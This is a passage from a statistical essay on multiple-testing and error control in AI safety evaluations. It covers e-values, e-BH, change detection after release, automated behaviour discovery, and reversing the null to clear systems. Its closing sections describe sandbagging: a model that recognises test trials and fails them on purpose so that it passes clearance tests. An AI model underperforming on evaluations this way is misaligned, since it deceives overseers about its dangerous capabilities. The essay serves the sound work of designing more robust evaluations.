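| 2 | B, approval bypass | 56 | 5 | 280 | 100 |
| 3 | D, sandbox escape | 12.4 | 6 | 74 | 66.7 |
| 4 | C, false reporting | 23 | 3 | 69 | 50 |
| 5 | E, pathogen advice | 6.4 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 40 |
| 6 | F, sabotage | 3.4 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 33.3 |
| 7 | G, self-copying | 0.83 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 28.6 |
| 8 | H, manipulation | 0.15 | 1.1 | 0.17 | 25 |
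| 9 | I, sandbagging | 0.03 | 0.9 | 0.03 | 22.2 |
| 10 | J, fraud help | 0.004 | 0.7 | 0.003 | 20 |

E-BH now flags A to D. Neither round alone would have flagged anything, since no second-round e-value exceeds 6. The evaluator could instead have spent most of the new trials on the first few indicators, or skipped fraud help and given it an e-value of 1 for the round.

The second-round e-values must remain valid given the first-round results, and they may not if the same judge scores the new trials. Suppose a judge is equally likely to be harsh or lenient, and a harmless indicator's e-value averages 1.5 under a harsh judge and 0.5 under a lenient one. Each round's e-value is valid on its own, because its overall average is 1. But if the same judge scores both rounds, the product averages (1.5² + 0.5²)/2 = 1.25, and after five rounds it averages 3.8. Drawing a new judge at random for each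 round would solve the problem in this example, because each round's e-value would then average 1 regardless of the earlier results.

### What a stopping rule may know

The evaluator above made one decision to stop for all ten indicators. Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure*, point out that ten e-processes, each valid on its own, are not enough for a shared decision of this kind. Statisticians usually prove that an indicator's e-process is valid for stopping rules based on that indicator's data, which makes it a local e-process. The evaluator's stopping rule depends on data from all ten indicators, so each e-process must be global, meaning that it remains valid under such rules too. With global e-processes, the evaluator can run e-BH after every step and stop at any time, and the FDR is at most α however the indicators are correlated.

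Their counterexample uses coin tosses. One indicator's results are fair tosses, and its e-process multiplies by 1.5 for heads and 0.5 for tails. Another indicator's results reveal the first indicator's next toss. After one toss, an evaluator who sees both indicators' results continues only if the next toss will be heads. The four equally likely outcomes give e-values of 2.25, 1.5, 0.75 and 0.5, which average 1.25 although the null hypothesis is true. Something similar could happen in an AI evaluation if a fast judge scored transcripts for cyber risks before a slower judge scored the same transcripts for biological risks. A fault in those transcripts would show up in the cyber scores first.

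Wang and colleagues rule this out by requiring that, given the prompts in the current step, the new scores are independent of all earlier prompts and scores. The ten scores within a step may depend on each other in any way, and the evaluator may use earlier results to choose the next prompts. The condition fails if a hidden influence carries over from one step to the next, as when an agent remembers earlier trials. An evaluator could come close to meeting it by starting every trial from a fresh copy of the system and updating all ten indicators together.

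If the e-processes are valid only locally, the reciprocal of each stopped e-process is still a valid p-value. e-BH therefore has the same false discovery rate bound as BH under arbitrary dependence, which is 14.6% for ten indicators at α = 0.05. A judge's persistent leaning is a worse problem because it can make even a single e-process invalid.

### When more data removes a flag

Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide (2025), in *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes*, assume that all the e-processes are valid given the pooled information, which they say is necessary for joint validity under stopping. Even then, they find that an evaluator can come to regret collecting more data.

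Suppose a third round gives e-values of 1 for A and B, 0.6 for false reporting (C) and 0.8 for sandbox escape (D). C's product falls to 41 and D's to 60, and e-BH flags only A and B. If the evaluator had left C out of the third round, its product would have stayed at 69, and e-BH would have flagged both C and D as well. The extra data about false reporting therefore removed the flag for sandbox escape. An evaluator would have to choose carefully which indicators to keep testing, and a developer who wanted fewer flags could ask for more trials on any indicator whose product seemed likely to fall.

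This regret cannot arise with a single indicator, because Ville's inequality covers the highest value the e-process ever reaches. Tavyrikov and colleagues argue that methods for many indicators should also use these running maxima, so that no flag disappears. But under arbitrary dependence, plain e-BH applied to the maxima can fail to control the FDR at α. In their counterexample, two harmless indicators have e-processes that tend to rise at different times, and the resulting FDR is about 1.08α. Closed e-BH also fails to control the FDR in this example.

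They restore control with an adjuster, a function such as √x − 1 that shrinks the running maximum enough to turn it back into an e-process. This adjuster reduces A's maximum from 768 to 26.7, and A would need a maximum of about 40,400 to be flagged on its own. In their simulation of 200 correlated tests, the adjusted method lost considerable power, while e-BH on the unadjusted maxima kept the false discovery rate below α, though without a guarantee. Adjusters also work for local e-processes, so they remove the need for the condition on shared information.

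For a short list, Holm's rule is a less demanding solution. By Ville's inequality, the reciprocal of each e-process's running maximum is a p-value that is valid at all times. These p-values are 0.0013 for A, 0.0036 for B and 0.013 for D, so Holm's rule flags A and B. Flags can never disappear, and the chance of any false flag stays below 5% throughout. Each e-process only has to be valid for its own data.

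### Monitoring a released system

After a release, a developer may track the same indicators in everyday use, where a danger can appear late, perhaps because of an update or because users discover a new technique. Engineers often judge a monitor meant to detect such a change by its average run length, the expected time until its first false alarm if nothing changes.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2026), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that a finite average run length is incompatible with controlling the FDR at every stopping time. If the average run length is finite, a system that never changes is certain to trigger an alarm eventually. An evaluator who reports at the first alarm will then report only false flags, so the FDR and FWER under that stopping rule are both 100%. A longer average run length, such as 10,000 observations, delays the false report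 but doesn't prevent it.

They propose limiting the error in proportion to the expected monitoring time, a standard they call error over patience:

$$\frac{\text{FDR at }\tau}{\mathbb{E}[\tau]}\le\alpha\quad\text{for every stopping time }\tau\text{ with }\mathbb{E}[\tau]<\infty$$

A developer who expects to monitor for at most 52 weeks and wants an FDR of at most 5% can set α = 0.05/52, even if the reporting time depends on the data. This standard also implies an average run length of at least 1/α, which is 1,040 weeks here.

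To meet it, they replace each e-process with an e-detector, whose expected value may grow with time but never exceeds the expected time spent monitoring. If Lₜ is an indicator's e-value for week t alone, one e-detector follows the rule

$$M_t=(M_{t-1}+1)\,L_t,\qquad M_0=0$$

In betting terms, the developer adds a dollar every week and bets the whole balance. If nothing has changed, the expected balance after t weeks is at most the t dollars paid in. The procedure then applies the e-BH thresholds to the indicators' balances. The proof is the same as for e-BH, except that the bound on each expected value is the expected monitoring time instead of 1.

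The weekly dollar makes late changes easier to catch. Suppose an indicator has a weekly e-value of 0.5 for 40 quiet weeks, and then a danger appears and raises it to 4. The table shows how long three kinds of monitor would take to flag the indicator if none of the other nine fired.

| Monitor | Value needed | Weeks from the change to the flag |
|---|---|---|
| E-process that starts in week 1 | 200 | 24 |
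| E-process spread over possible starting weeks | 200 | 9 |
| E-detector with α = 0.05/52 | 10,400 | 7 |

The plain e-process falls almost to zero in the quiet weeks and then has to recover. The spread version divides a starting value of 1 among the weeks in which the danger could begin, giving week j a share of 1/(j(j + 1)). It controls the ordinary FDR at every stopping time, and a system that never changes has at most a 5% chance of ever triggering an alarm. But later weeks get smaller shares, so a danger that appears after several years takes longer to flag. The e-detector reacts equally fast in any year, but it will eventually raise false alarms.

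Someone who reports when an alarm sounds needs more than FDR control at each fixed time. Dandapanthula and Ramdas simulated 100 independent streams for 400 steps. When no stream changed, one existing method had an FDR of about 5% at each fixed time they checked, as designed. When they stopped at its first alarm, its FDR was 90.6%, compared with 2.7% for their procedure. A version of the existing method that also allows for the 400 possible stopping times avoids this problem but is slower. When half the streams changed, that version took 38 or 39 steps on average to make its first report after the change, while their procedure took about 29.

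Monitoring streams without correcting for how many there are detects changes only slightly sooner. Separate monitors, each adjusted only for the length of monitoring, took 68 steps to identify 80% of the 50 changed streams, while the joint procedure took 77. The separate monitors also raised a false alarm in 97% of the runs in which nothing changed.

The guarantee covers only the indicators flagged at the time of the report. If a developer keeps a list of every indicator ever flagged, the share of false flags on that list may be higher.

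### Indicators that arrive one at a time

Evaluators also add indicators to the list as new threats appear. Online FDR methods handle such a stream of hypotheses, which may never end. In the basic scheme, described in *SCORE* (2026), the evaluator decides on each hypothesis as it arrives and flags the t-th one if its e-value is at least 1/αₜ. The methods differ in how they set αₜ.

One approach divides a total weight of 1 among all future positions in advance. If position t receives a weight of 1/(t(t + 1)), the tenth indicator needs an e-value of 2,200 to be flagged on its own at α = 0.05, compared with 200 on a fixed list of ten. Another approach, α-investing, uses part of an error budget on each test and regains some with each flag. *e-GAI* (2025) does this with e-values that remain valid given everything observed before. *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure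 and compound e-values* (2026) extends the closure principle to tests that arrive in sequence.

Because each flag adds to the budget for later tests, an evaluator could make a doubtful indicator easier to flag by first running several tests that are certain to fire. This is another form of padding, so someone should approve the order of the tests as well as their content.

### A language model that proposes the indicators

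In automated auditing, an AI system decides what to test. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, used one model to propose patterns in another model's behaviour and test them. It distinguishes patterns from single examples, which show that a behaviour is possible. A pattern is a claim about how often a behaviour occurs with a certain kind of prompt, so it has a null hypothesis, such as "the model's summaries of famous novels exceed 100 words at most 20% of the time".

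Their method, DISCO, spends a fixed budget of queries in rounds:

1. An agent (a language model with statistical tools) selects a hypothesis, either a new one or one it has tested before. It fixes the statistical test and the baseline before the first query.
2. It generates a batch of new prompts, and the target model answers them.
3. The test gives a p-value, and DISCO converts this into the e-value κp^(κ−1), where κ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen in advance.
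4. DISCO multiplies this e-value into the running e-process for that hypothesis.
5. When the budget runs out, DISCO applies e-BH to all the hypotheses it has tested.

The last step causes the difficulty because the e-BH thresholds depend on the number of hypotheses K, and in a search K can depend on the results. Suppose that every hypothesis is a false lead and that the agent applies e-BH to all the hypotheses tested so far after each test, stopping as soon as one is flagged. Let the k-th e-value be 20k with probability 1/(20k) and 0 otherwise, so that each is valid. At α = 0.05, the only nonzero e-value among k must reach 20k to be flagged, so the k-th test raises a false flag with probability 1/(20k). If the agent tests up to ten hypotheses, the chance of a false flag is 13.8%, which is also the FDR because every flag would be false.

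A safe alternative is to fix a maximum number of hypotheses in advance and give the untested ones an e-value of 0. With 900 queries in batches of 30, the maximum is 30 hypotheses. If the agent keeps returning to promising hypotheses and tests only 12, all the thresholds are 2.5 times as high as they would be for a list of 12. DISCO avoids this increase by using the number actually tested, but it has to restrict the search.

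### Freezing, binning and the guarantee

The first restriction is freezing, which means the agent cannot return to a hypothesis whose e-value has reached a ceiling or that has gone through a maximum number of rounds. In the experiments on language and image models, the ceiling was 50 and the maximum was three rounds.

The second is binning. When the agent chooses what to test next, it sees only the range that contains each e-value, not the exact number or the target model's replies. The experiments used three ranges, which were below 0.99, from 0.99 to 50, and 50 or above. DISCO also abandons any hypothesis whose e-value falls into the lowest range.

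Binning repairs the proof of e-BH. Once we know which ranges the e-value of a false lead has passed through, its exact value tells us nothing more about what the agent did next, and so nothing more about K. In the simplest version, with one range below the ceiling and one above, let P be the probability that a false lead reaches the ceiling within the allowed rounds. Let A be the largest expected e-value, after any allowed number of rounds, of a false lead that has stayed below the ceiling. If the agent can test at most K̄ hypotheses, then

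$$\mathrm{FDR}\le\alpha A+\bar K P$$

The first term is the usual e-BH bound for searches in which no false lead reaches the ceiling. The second term covers the remaining searches, using the worst case in which every flag is false. With κ = 0.5, a ceiling of 200, three rounds, at most 30 hypotheses and α = 0.05, A is about 1 and P is 0.00006, so the bound is 5.2%. With κ = 0.2 and a ceiling of 50, the bound is 12%. A more careful calculation based on the query budget lowers this to 6.8%.

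These figures require p-values with a known distribution under the null hypothesis. The experiments ensured this by randomizing each p-value so that it was uniform. If the p-values are valid but their distribution is unknown, Ville's inequality guarantees only that P is at most 1 divided by the ceiling. With a ceiling of 200, that bound would be 20% instead of 5.2%. The proof also assumes that, given the prompt, each of the target model's replies is independent of earlier ones, which is reasonable for a fixed model without memory.

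In the main experiments, Madras and colleagues used a bound calculated after each search from the number of hypotheses and rounds. It keeps the FDR at or below 10% if no false lead reaches the ceiling. They put the average chance of a false lead reaching the ceiling at about 3%, and counting those searches as complete failures raises the overall bound to about 13%. Some searches also used a version of DISCO without binning, in which the agent sees exact e-values and replies. This version's bound can become useless if a hypothesis ends with a large e-value just below the ceiling.

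### What the searches found

The agents worked on five tasks, two with text and three with images. The table gives the average number of true discoveries per search for DISCO and for the version of e-BH with a fixed maximum.

| Task | Question for the agent | Fixed maximum | DISCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word count | For which dishes does the model write longer recipes in French than in English? | 3.7 | 5.6 |
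| Hedging | When does it answer without hedging words? | 6.5 | 11.7 |
| Cats | When does it draw cats of one colour too often? | 3.1 | 6.5 |
| Handedness | When does it draw right-handed people too often? | 8.2 | 13.2 |
| Symmetry | When does it mirror a pattern correctly? | 1.0 | 1.1 |

Nobody has a complete list of a model's behaviours, so the researchers estimated the FDR by replication. They ran 100 new queries for each reported behaviour and calculated a new p-value. Under the null hypothesis, half of these p-values should be above 0.5, whereas a real pattern rarely gives such a high value. Doubling the number above 0.5 therefore estimates the number of false discoveries. If three of 20 reported behaviours had p-values above 0.5, the estimated FDR would be 30%. In the table, a discovery counts as true if its new p-value was 0.05 or lower, which can miss small but real effects. The new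 queries came from the same kind of prompt generator, so neither measure shows whether a pattern would hold for prompts written differently.

The study first examined five existing ways of auditing a model without statistical tests. These ranged from asking the target model to describe its own behaviour to using an investigator agent that plans its queries from a log it keeps. Their average FDRs were between roughly 40% and 95%. The results also depended heavily on which model did the auditing. On the word-count task, a method that searches for edge cases had an FDR of 83% with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the auditor and 8% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The investigator agent's FDR was 19% with Gemini and 45% with Claude.

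Madras and colleagues then had each method use half of its queries to search for hypotheses and half to test them, and applied e-BH at α = 0.1 to the results. This brought most FDRs down to around the 10% target or below, but a few combinations stayed well above it. Self-description still had an FDR of 29% on the handedness task, perhaps because some of its hypotheses were too vague to test properly. With the total number of queries unchanged, true discoveries fell by 36% on average.

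DISCO recovered the lost power, averaging about seven true discoveries per search on both text and image tasks, compared with about three for the best of the older methods with e-BH. Its estimated FDR was 1% or less, so it left most of the permitted error unused. The exception was symmetry, where DISCO found about one pattern, slightly fewer than the investigator agent with e-BH.

A cruder rule did almost as well in these tasks. It flagged any hypothesis whose e-value reached 1/α, without correcting for the number tested, and its estimated FDR was also about 1%. But it failed to control the FDR in a synthetic search where few patterns were real, and searches for dangers are likely to resemble that case. If only three of 30 proposed patterns are real, testing each at 10% allows up to 2.7 false flags on average, alongside at most three true ones.

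All five tasks concerned harmless behaviours, many of them common enough to show up in a few dozen replies. Dangerous behaviour may be much rarer. If the acceptable rate of a behaviour is 1% and the model's true rate is 2%, a batch of 30 queries will contain no instances of it about 55% of the time. With κ = 0.5, the e-value for a batch with no instances is always below 0.99, so DISCO would abandon the hypothesis after one round. To look for rare dangers with DISCO, an evaluator would need much larger batches or a lower cutoff for abandoning a hypothesis.

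## Missed dangers, unequal costs and the burden of proof

The error rates used so far count false alarms but not missed dangers. An evaluator who never flags anything has an FWER and an FDR of zero, however dangerous the system is. If a miss costs more than a false alarm, the evaluator has to account for that cost when deciding what to flag. In some cases, it makes sense to treat a system as dangerous until tests show otherwise.

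### Two ways to measure misses

Power is the probability of flagging a real danger. The false non-discovery rate is the counterpart of the FDR for unflagged indicators. If T real dangers go unflagged on a list of m indicators with R flags, it is

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{T}{\max(m-R,1)}\right]$$

The false non-discovery rate can be low even when an evaluator misses many dangers. Suppose that 10 of 100 indicators measure real dangers like the one in the sandbox test, with 200 trials, a threshold rate of 5% and a true rate of 10%. Bonferroni's correction has a 35% chance of flagging each one, so it misses 6.5 of the ten on average. But about 96 indicators remain unflagged, so the false non-discovery rate is only about 7%. Flagging nothing would raise it only to 10%. An evaluator should therefore also report the power to detect a danger of a stated size.

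### Setting the cutoff from the costs

A Bayesian evaluator works with the probability that an indicator's null hypothesis is true given its result. Call this probability ℓ. If a false alarm costs c_F and a miss costs c_M, flagging has an expected cost of ℓc_F, and not flagging has an expected cost of (1 − ℓ)c_M. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

$$\ell\le\frac{c_M}{c_M+c_F}$$

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff for ℓ is 20/21, so the evaluator should flag any indicator with at least a 4.8% probability of danger. A cutoff of 5% for ℓ would require at least a 95% probability of danger. Soloff, Xiang and Fithian (2022) point out in *The edge of discovery* that this cutoff implies a false alarm is 19 times as bad as a miss. Few people would accept that ratio when the danger is that an AI will help someone with a dangerous microbe.

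Efron and colleagues named ℓ the local false discovery rate in 2001. Let π₀ now be the prior probability that a null hypothesis is true, and let L be the likelihood ratio for a real danger against a harmless indicator. Then

$$\ell=\frac{\pi_0}{\pi_0+(1-\pi_0)L}$$

The e-values calculated earlier for an effect of 2.5 standard errors are likelihood ratios of this kind. The table converts them into probabilities of danger for three values of the base rate, 1 − π₀.

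| Indicator | Likelihood ratio | Base rate 1% | Base rate 10% | Base rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, exploit writing | 192 | 66% | 96% | 99% |
| B, approval bypass | 56 | 36% | 86% | 98% |
| C, false reporting | 23 | 19% | 72% | 96% |
| D, sandbox escape | 12.4 | 11% | 58% | 93% |
| E, pathogen advice | 6.4 | 6% | 42% | 87% |
| F, sabotage | 3.4 | 3% | 27% | 77% |
| G, self-copying | 0.83 | 0.8% | 8% | 45% |
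| H, manipulation | 0.15 | 0.2% | 1.7% | 13% |
| I, sandbagging | 0.03 | 0.03% | 0.4% | 3% |
| J, fraud help | 0.004 | 0.004% | 0.04% | 0.4% |

If the base rate is 10% and a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, the evaluator flags A to G, whereas a 5% cutoff for ℓ at the same base rate would flag only A. The harm from each kind of error can also differ between indicators, so the evaluator could set a much lower bar for flagging pathogen advice than for flagging fraud help.

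When the base rate is above 4.8%, the 20-to-1 rule flags an indicator before any testing, so the purpose of testing is to clear the system.

The cost ratio depends on who bears the costs. A false alarm mostly causes delay and extra work for the developer, while a missed danger can harm people who had no part in the decision. Greenland and Hofman (2019), in *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism*, note that people who agree about everything else can still disagree about the costs of errors, and that data need not resolve the disagreement. A developer should therefore not set the ratio alone.

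### Why a 5% FDR is not a 5% cutoff

The FDR is an average over the whole list, whereas the cost rule applies to each flag separately. With a base rate of 50%, the five indicators that BH flags at α = 0.05 (A to E) have an average ℓ of about 5.5%. Pathogen advice has an ℓ of 13%, but stronger flags such as exploit writing, at 0.5%, offset it in the average.

Soloff and colleagues reran the simulations from Benjamini and Hochberg's original paper and found that, in some settings, the flag with the largest p-value was false more than 30% of the time, although the FDR was at most 5%. An evaluator who would accept one false alarm for every 19 real dangers should drop such a flag. For this evaluator, a list on which exactly 5% of the flags are false is no better than flagging nothing, because the harm from the false flags cancels the benefit of the true ones.

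One proposed rule controls the probability that the last flag, the one with the largest p-value, is false. The evaluator chooses a level λ, subtracts λk/m from the k-th smallest of the m p-values, and flags every indicator up to the rank where the result is lowest. If no result is below zero, the evaluator flags nothing. With λ = 0.05, the rule flags A to C among the ten indicators. For an evaluator who considers a miss 20 times as bad as a false flag, λ is 20/21, and the rule flags A to G.

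This rule does not require a base rate. If the p-values are independent and those of harmless indicators are evenly spread, the last flag is false with probability at most λ. However, a shared judge makes independence doubtful.

### What the Bayesian rule requires

To calculate ℓ, the evaluator needs a base rate and a model of the results that real dangers produce. With a long list of tests, the data can supply both. *A frequentist local false discovery rate* (Xiang, Soloff and Fithian, 2025) defines ℓ without a prior, as the share of null hypotheses among all the tests that would give a particular result. The paper estimates ℓ for 1,147 bacterial species in a study of how storage affects laboratory samples. Ten danger indicators are far too few for such an estimate, so the base rate has to come from earlier models or expert judgement. The base rate may also differ between kinds of danger,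 in which case pooling them would give the wrong probability for each.

Dependence between indicators also affects how likely a low p-value is to reflect a real danger. Suppose the base rate is 10% and, in one evaluation out of twelve, the fault described earlier pushes the p-values of six indicators below 0.05. If the tests are otherwise independent, six or more p-values that low would appear without the fault in only about one evaluation in 2,000. Six low p-values therefore almost certainly come from the fault, but an evaluator who applied the formula for ℓ to each indicator separately would conclude that several dangers were probably real.

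Greenland and Hofman recommend hierarchical models, which estimate related effects together and use what they have in common. For an AI evaluation, such a model could include effects for the judge and the scaffold, but the evaluator can estimate them only by using several judges and scaffolds.

### The case against any adjustment

If misses matter so much, an evaluator might reasonably ask whether to correct for the number of tests at all. Rothman's *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990) argued against it because corrections reduce errors about absent effects by increasing errors about real ones. Rothman also objected to the "universal null hypothesis" behind corrections, which makes chance the first explanation for whatever researchers observe. He argued that science instead assumes nature follows regular laws, and that researchers who are too afraid of false leads will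 miss important findings.

*Multiple secondary outcome analyses* (Parker and Weir, 2022) gives an example of this danger from a drug trial with over 17,000 patients, in which a stomach medicine raised the odds of intestinal infection by about a third (p = 0.04). The trial's investigators advised caution because they had not adjusted for multiple testing, although they had named this infection in advance as a safety outcome. Parker and Weir accept that the evidence was modest, but they question whether a safety signal deserves less attention merely because the trial measured other outcomes too. The chance of a false alarm on one particular outcome does not grow with the number of outcomes measured.

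Frane replies to Rothman that the Bonferroni correction limits false flags even when only some of the null hypotheses are true, so it does not depend on the universal null hypothesis. Greenland and Hofman also disagree with Rothman, and consider a ban on adjustment as extreme as adjusting for everything. They argue that nobody can judge the role of chance by intuition in a large search for weak effects. But they think the Bonferroni correction makes sense only when real effects are very rare and false positives do far more harm than misses.

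Pawitan and Sjölander (2020), in *Dealing with multiple testing*, trace the disagreement to differences between fields. Geneticists once tested a few candidate genes at a time and spent years on findings that failed to replicate. They now test about a million genetic variants at once and accept a p-value threshold of 0.00000005, although it misses many real effects. Researchers usually do not adjust for multiple testing in fields where leads are scarce and true discoveries are rare but fundamental.

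Hoffmann, Lemster and colleagues (2026), in *When to Adjust for Multiple Testing*, propose that researchers should adjust if and only if they emphasise some tests because of their small p-values. A company that tests three doses of a drug and then markets only the dose with a significant result would have to adjust, even if it described the tests as three separate questions. Similarly, an evaluator could publish ten unadjusted p-values with equal emphasis, but would have to adjust before singling out the indicators that fired.

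This rule determines when a correction is needed, but not how many misses to accept. Rothman's policy doesn't determine that either, because the usual cutoff of 0.05 also has no special connection to the costs. For example, self-copying (G) has a p-value of 0.12, so an uncorrected test at 0.05 would not flag it, but the 20-to-1 rule with a base rate of 10% would.

The case against adjusting for multiple tests is strongest when the list of indicators is short and flags are quick to follow up. At the 5% level, uncorrected tests of ten harmless indicators raise at most 0.5 false flags on average. If each flag takes a day of further testing, that is at most half a day of wasted work on average, which is a small burden for catching more dangers. With 1,000 harmless indicators, the same policy could waste an average of 50 days per evaluation.

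### Reducing misses without abandoning error control

The simplest remedy is to raise α. If the sandbox problem is the only real danger on a list of ten, raising α from 0.05 to 0.20 under Holm's rule increases the chance of flagging it from 53% to 72%. The evaluator then accepts up to a 20% chance of at least one false flag. At α = 0.20, BH would flag A to G in the running example.

Bonferroni's correction also lets an evaluator give the gravest indicators larger shares of α, provided the shares are set before the results are seen. If pathogen advice gets half of the 0.05 and each of the other nine indicators gets 0.0028, the correction flags pathogen advice (p = 0.023) as well as exploit writing and approval bypass, and the FWER is still at most 5%. If each of the ten tests uses 200 trials to check whether the success rate exceeds 5%, the chance of flagging a true rate of 10% rises from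 53% to 79% for the favoured indicator. The chance stays the same for the other nine in this case, because cutoffs of 0.005 and 0.0028 both require 20 successes.

Running fresh trials on the indicators flagged first, as in the earlier combination of BH and Holm's rule, also reduces misses, because it concentrates trials on the suspicious indicators. Suppose a system has a true rate of 10% on one indicator and exactly 5% on the other nine. The evaluator runs 200 trials on each, keeps every indicator with a p-value of 0.2 or less, runs 600 fresh trials on those, and applies Holm's rule to the new p-values at α = 0.05.

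This design uses about 3,270 trials on average and flags the real danger about 94% of the time. Spreading the same number of trials evenly over the ten indicators would flag it about 83% of the time. The first stage still misses the danger in about 6% of evaluations, and more testing in the second stage cannot correct those misses.

### Making danger the null hypothesis

All these remedies still treat a system as harmless until the data show otherwise, which can hide how little it has been studied. *Increasing public participation in controversies involving hazards* (1985) gives an example from 1966, when a committee advising the US Food and Drug Administration on the contraceptive pill reported "no adequate scientific data, at this time, proving these compounds unsafe". That could be true of a drug researchers had studied thoroughly or one they had barely studied.

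An evaluator can reverse the burden of proof by making the null hypothesis that the system is dangerous, meaning its true success rate is at or above the threshold. The evaluator then rejects the null only if the system succeeds few enough times. The level α now limits the chance of clearing a dangerous system. For these reversed tests, Holm's rule limits the chance of any wrong clearance, and BH limits the expected share of clearances that are wrong, under the same conditions on dependence as before.

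If the original and reversed tests use the same threshold rate, an indicator's reversed p-value is at least 1 minus its original one. In the running example, the highest original p-value is 0.83, for fraud help, so every reversed p-value is at least 0.17. The evaluator therefore cannot clear any of the ten indicators. The five that BH leaves unflagged are undecided, and a report would be wrong to call them safe.

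Ruling out a rare danger takes many trials. If the true success rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent trials is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299. By the same 5% standard, ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes 2,995 trials without a success, and 50 such trials rule out only rates above about 5.8%.

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) develops exact tests of this kind and calculates their power. It also describes a sequential version, in which the evaluator stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough, which reduces the average number of trials by up to 40% when the capability really is absent. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations had reported dangerous capabilities as absent after too little testing to support the accompanying policy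 claims.

A reversed test at the 5% level still ignores the consequences of each decision. In *Decision Analysis and Bioequivalence Trials*, which concerns trials that check whether two versions of a drug are equivalent, Lindley (1998) argued that declaring equivalence is a decision, and showed that weighing the consequences can give a seriously different answer from a significance test.

The same is true of clearing an AI system. Suppose its true rate is either 0 or 1%. An evaluator who starts with a 50% probability of danger lowers that to 4.7% after 299 clean trials, just low enough to clear the system under the 20-to-1 rule. One who starts with 90% is still at 31% after the same trials and should keep testing.

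### Clearing a system on every indicator

A release decision may require every indicator to pass. The null hypothesis is then that at least one danger is present, and the evaluator rejects it only if every reversed p-value is at or below α. Statisticians call this the intersection–union test, and Berger showed in 1982 that it requires no correction for the number of tests. If danger i is real, then

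$$\Pr(\text{clear every indicator})\le\Pr(\text{clear indicator } i)\le\alpha$$

The proof holds under arbitrary dependence because clearing the whole system requires clearing indicator i. Each extra indicator is another test the system must pass, so padding the list with harmless tests cannot help a dangerous system, although removing a test it would fail could.

An evaluator who wants to publish a list of individual clearances still needs a correction to limit the chance that any of them is wrong. With ten indicators and Bonferroni's correction, ruling out a 1% rate takes 528 clean trials per indicator instead of 299. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi provide corrections of this kind.

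Safe systems often fail when they must pass every test. If each of ten independent tests clears a safe system 90% of the time, all ten do so only 35% of the time. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe the same problem at Spotify, where a new feature must not make any of several "guardrail" measurements much worse. With ten independent guardrails and 80% power for each, a harmless feature passes them all less than 11% of the time. They divide the permitted chance of failing a harmless feature by the number of guardrails, so 90% joint power with ten tests requires 99% power for each.

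The table applies this to a system whose true rate on each of ten independent indicators is 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% limit. Each design has at most a 5% chance of clearing an indicator whose true rate is 1% or more.

| Trials per indicator | Successes allowed | Chance of passing one test | Chance of passing all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 74% | 5% |
| 473 | 1 | 92% | 42% |
| 773 | 3 | 99% | 92% |

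The shortest design therefore rejects 95% of systems that are ten times safer than the limit. An advantage of reversing the null is that it gives a developer who wants a fair chance of approval a reason to pay for more trials. Under the usual null, fewer trials make a clean report more likely.

An easier way to gain power is to relax α for each test, which *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* mentions as a remedy for the low power of the intersection–union test. That test is also often stricter than its nominal level. For example, if two dangers are exactly at the limit and their tests are independent, the chance of clearing both at α = 5% is α², or 0.25%, as *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021) explains. But if a system has only one real danger and easily passes the other nine tests, its chance of being wrongly cleared is almost the full α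 of a single test. Raising α to 20% would therefore clear such a system up to one time in five.

### When the measurement is invalid

Both kinds of test concern the rate the evaluator measures, which may differ from the rate that matters. Most tests of dangerous capabilities use proxy tasks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that evaluators cannot check whether an amateur could build a bioweapon with a model's help, but can check whether the model helps someone pass a multiple-choice test on making a pathogen. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) says that a success proves a capability exists, but a failure does not establish an upper limit on what the system might do elsewhere.

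Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is the hardest case. A model passes the test if it has no successes in 299 trials, which should happen at most 5% of the time if its true success rate is 1% or more. Suppose a model would succeed in 10% of real attempts, but it recognises 99% of trials as tests and fails those on purpose. Its success rate in testing is then 0.1%, so it passes 74% of the time. A model that recognises every trial always passes. Running more trials reduces the random error in the measured rate but does not bring that rate closer to 10%.

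When the null hypothesis is "no danger", a model that sandbags (hides its ability) lowers the power of the test, but the limit on false alarms still holds. When the null is "danger present", the error guarantee limits wrong clearances, so sandbagging breaks it. Reversing the null therefore makes valid measurement more important.

In the running example, the indicator for sandbagging (I) has an original p-value of 0.55, so the evaluator has neither flagged nor cleared it. Until the evaluator has other evidence that the model is trying its best, low counts on the remaining indicators are weak evidence of safety. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) likewise asks for evidence that evaluators guarded against sandbagging and against failing to draw out a model's full ability. It also advises placing less confidence in claims that a model lacks an ability as results approach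 a danger threshold.

A poor set of tests can miss dangers even if the model makes a full effort. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model a series of tests for increasing levels of danger. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, with sensitivity r, and a system has passed a threshold by a distance d, the chance that no test has yet revealed the crossing is

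$$e^{-rd}$$

With r = 2 and d = 0.5, that chance is 37%. Evaluators then underestimate the danger and notice the crossing only after the system or its successors have moved further beyond the threshold.

A margin of safety can compensate for a measurement error of limited size. *Safety Cases* (2024) argues that claims of inability are conservative only with a large margin, since later changes such as better scaffolds could make a system more capable. If the measured rate is at least a tenth of the true rate, ruling out a true rate of 1% requires ruling out a measured rate of 0.1%, which takes 2,995 clean trials instead of 299. The evaluator needs evidence for the factor of ten beyond the trial counts. No number of clean trials is enough if the model might be able to suppress a capability completely during testing.
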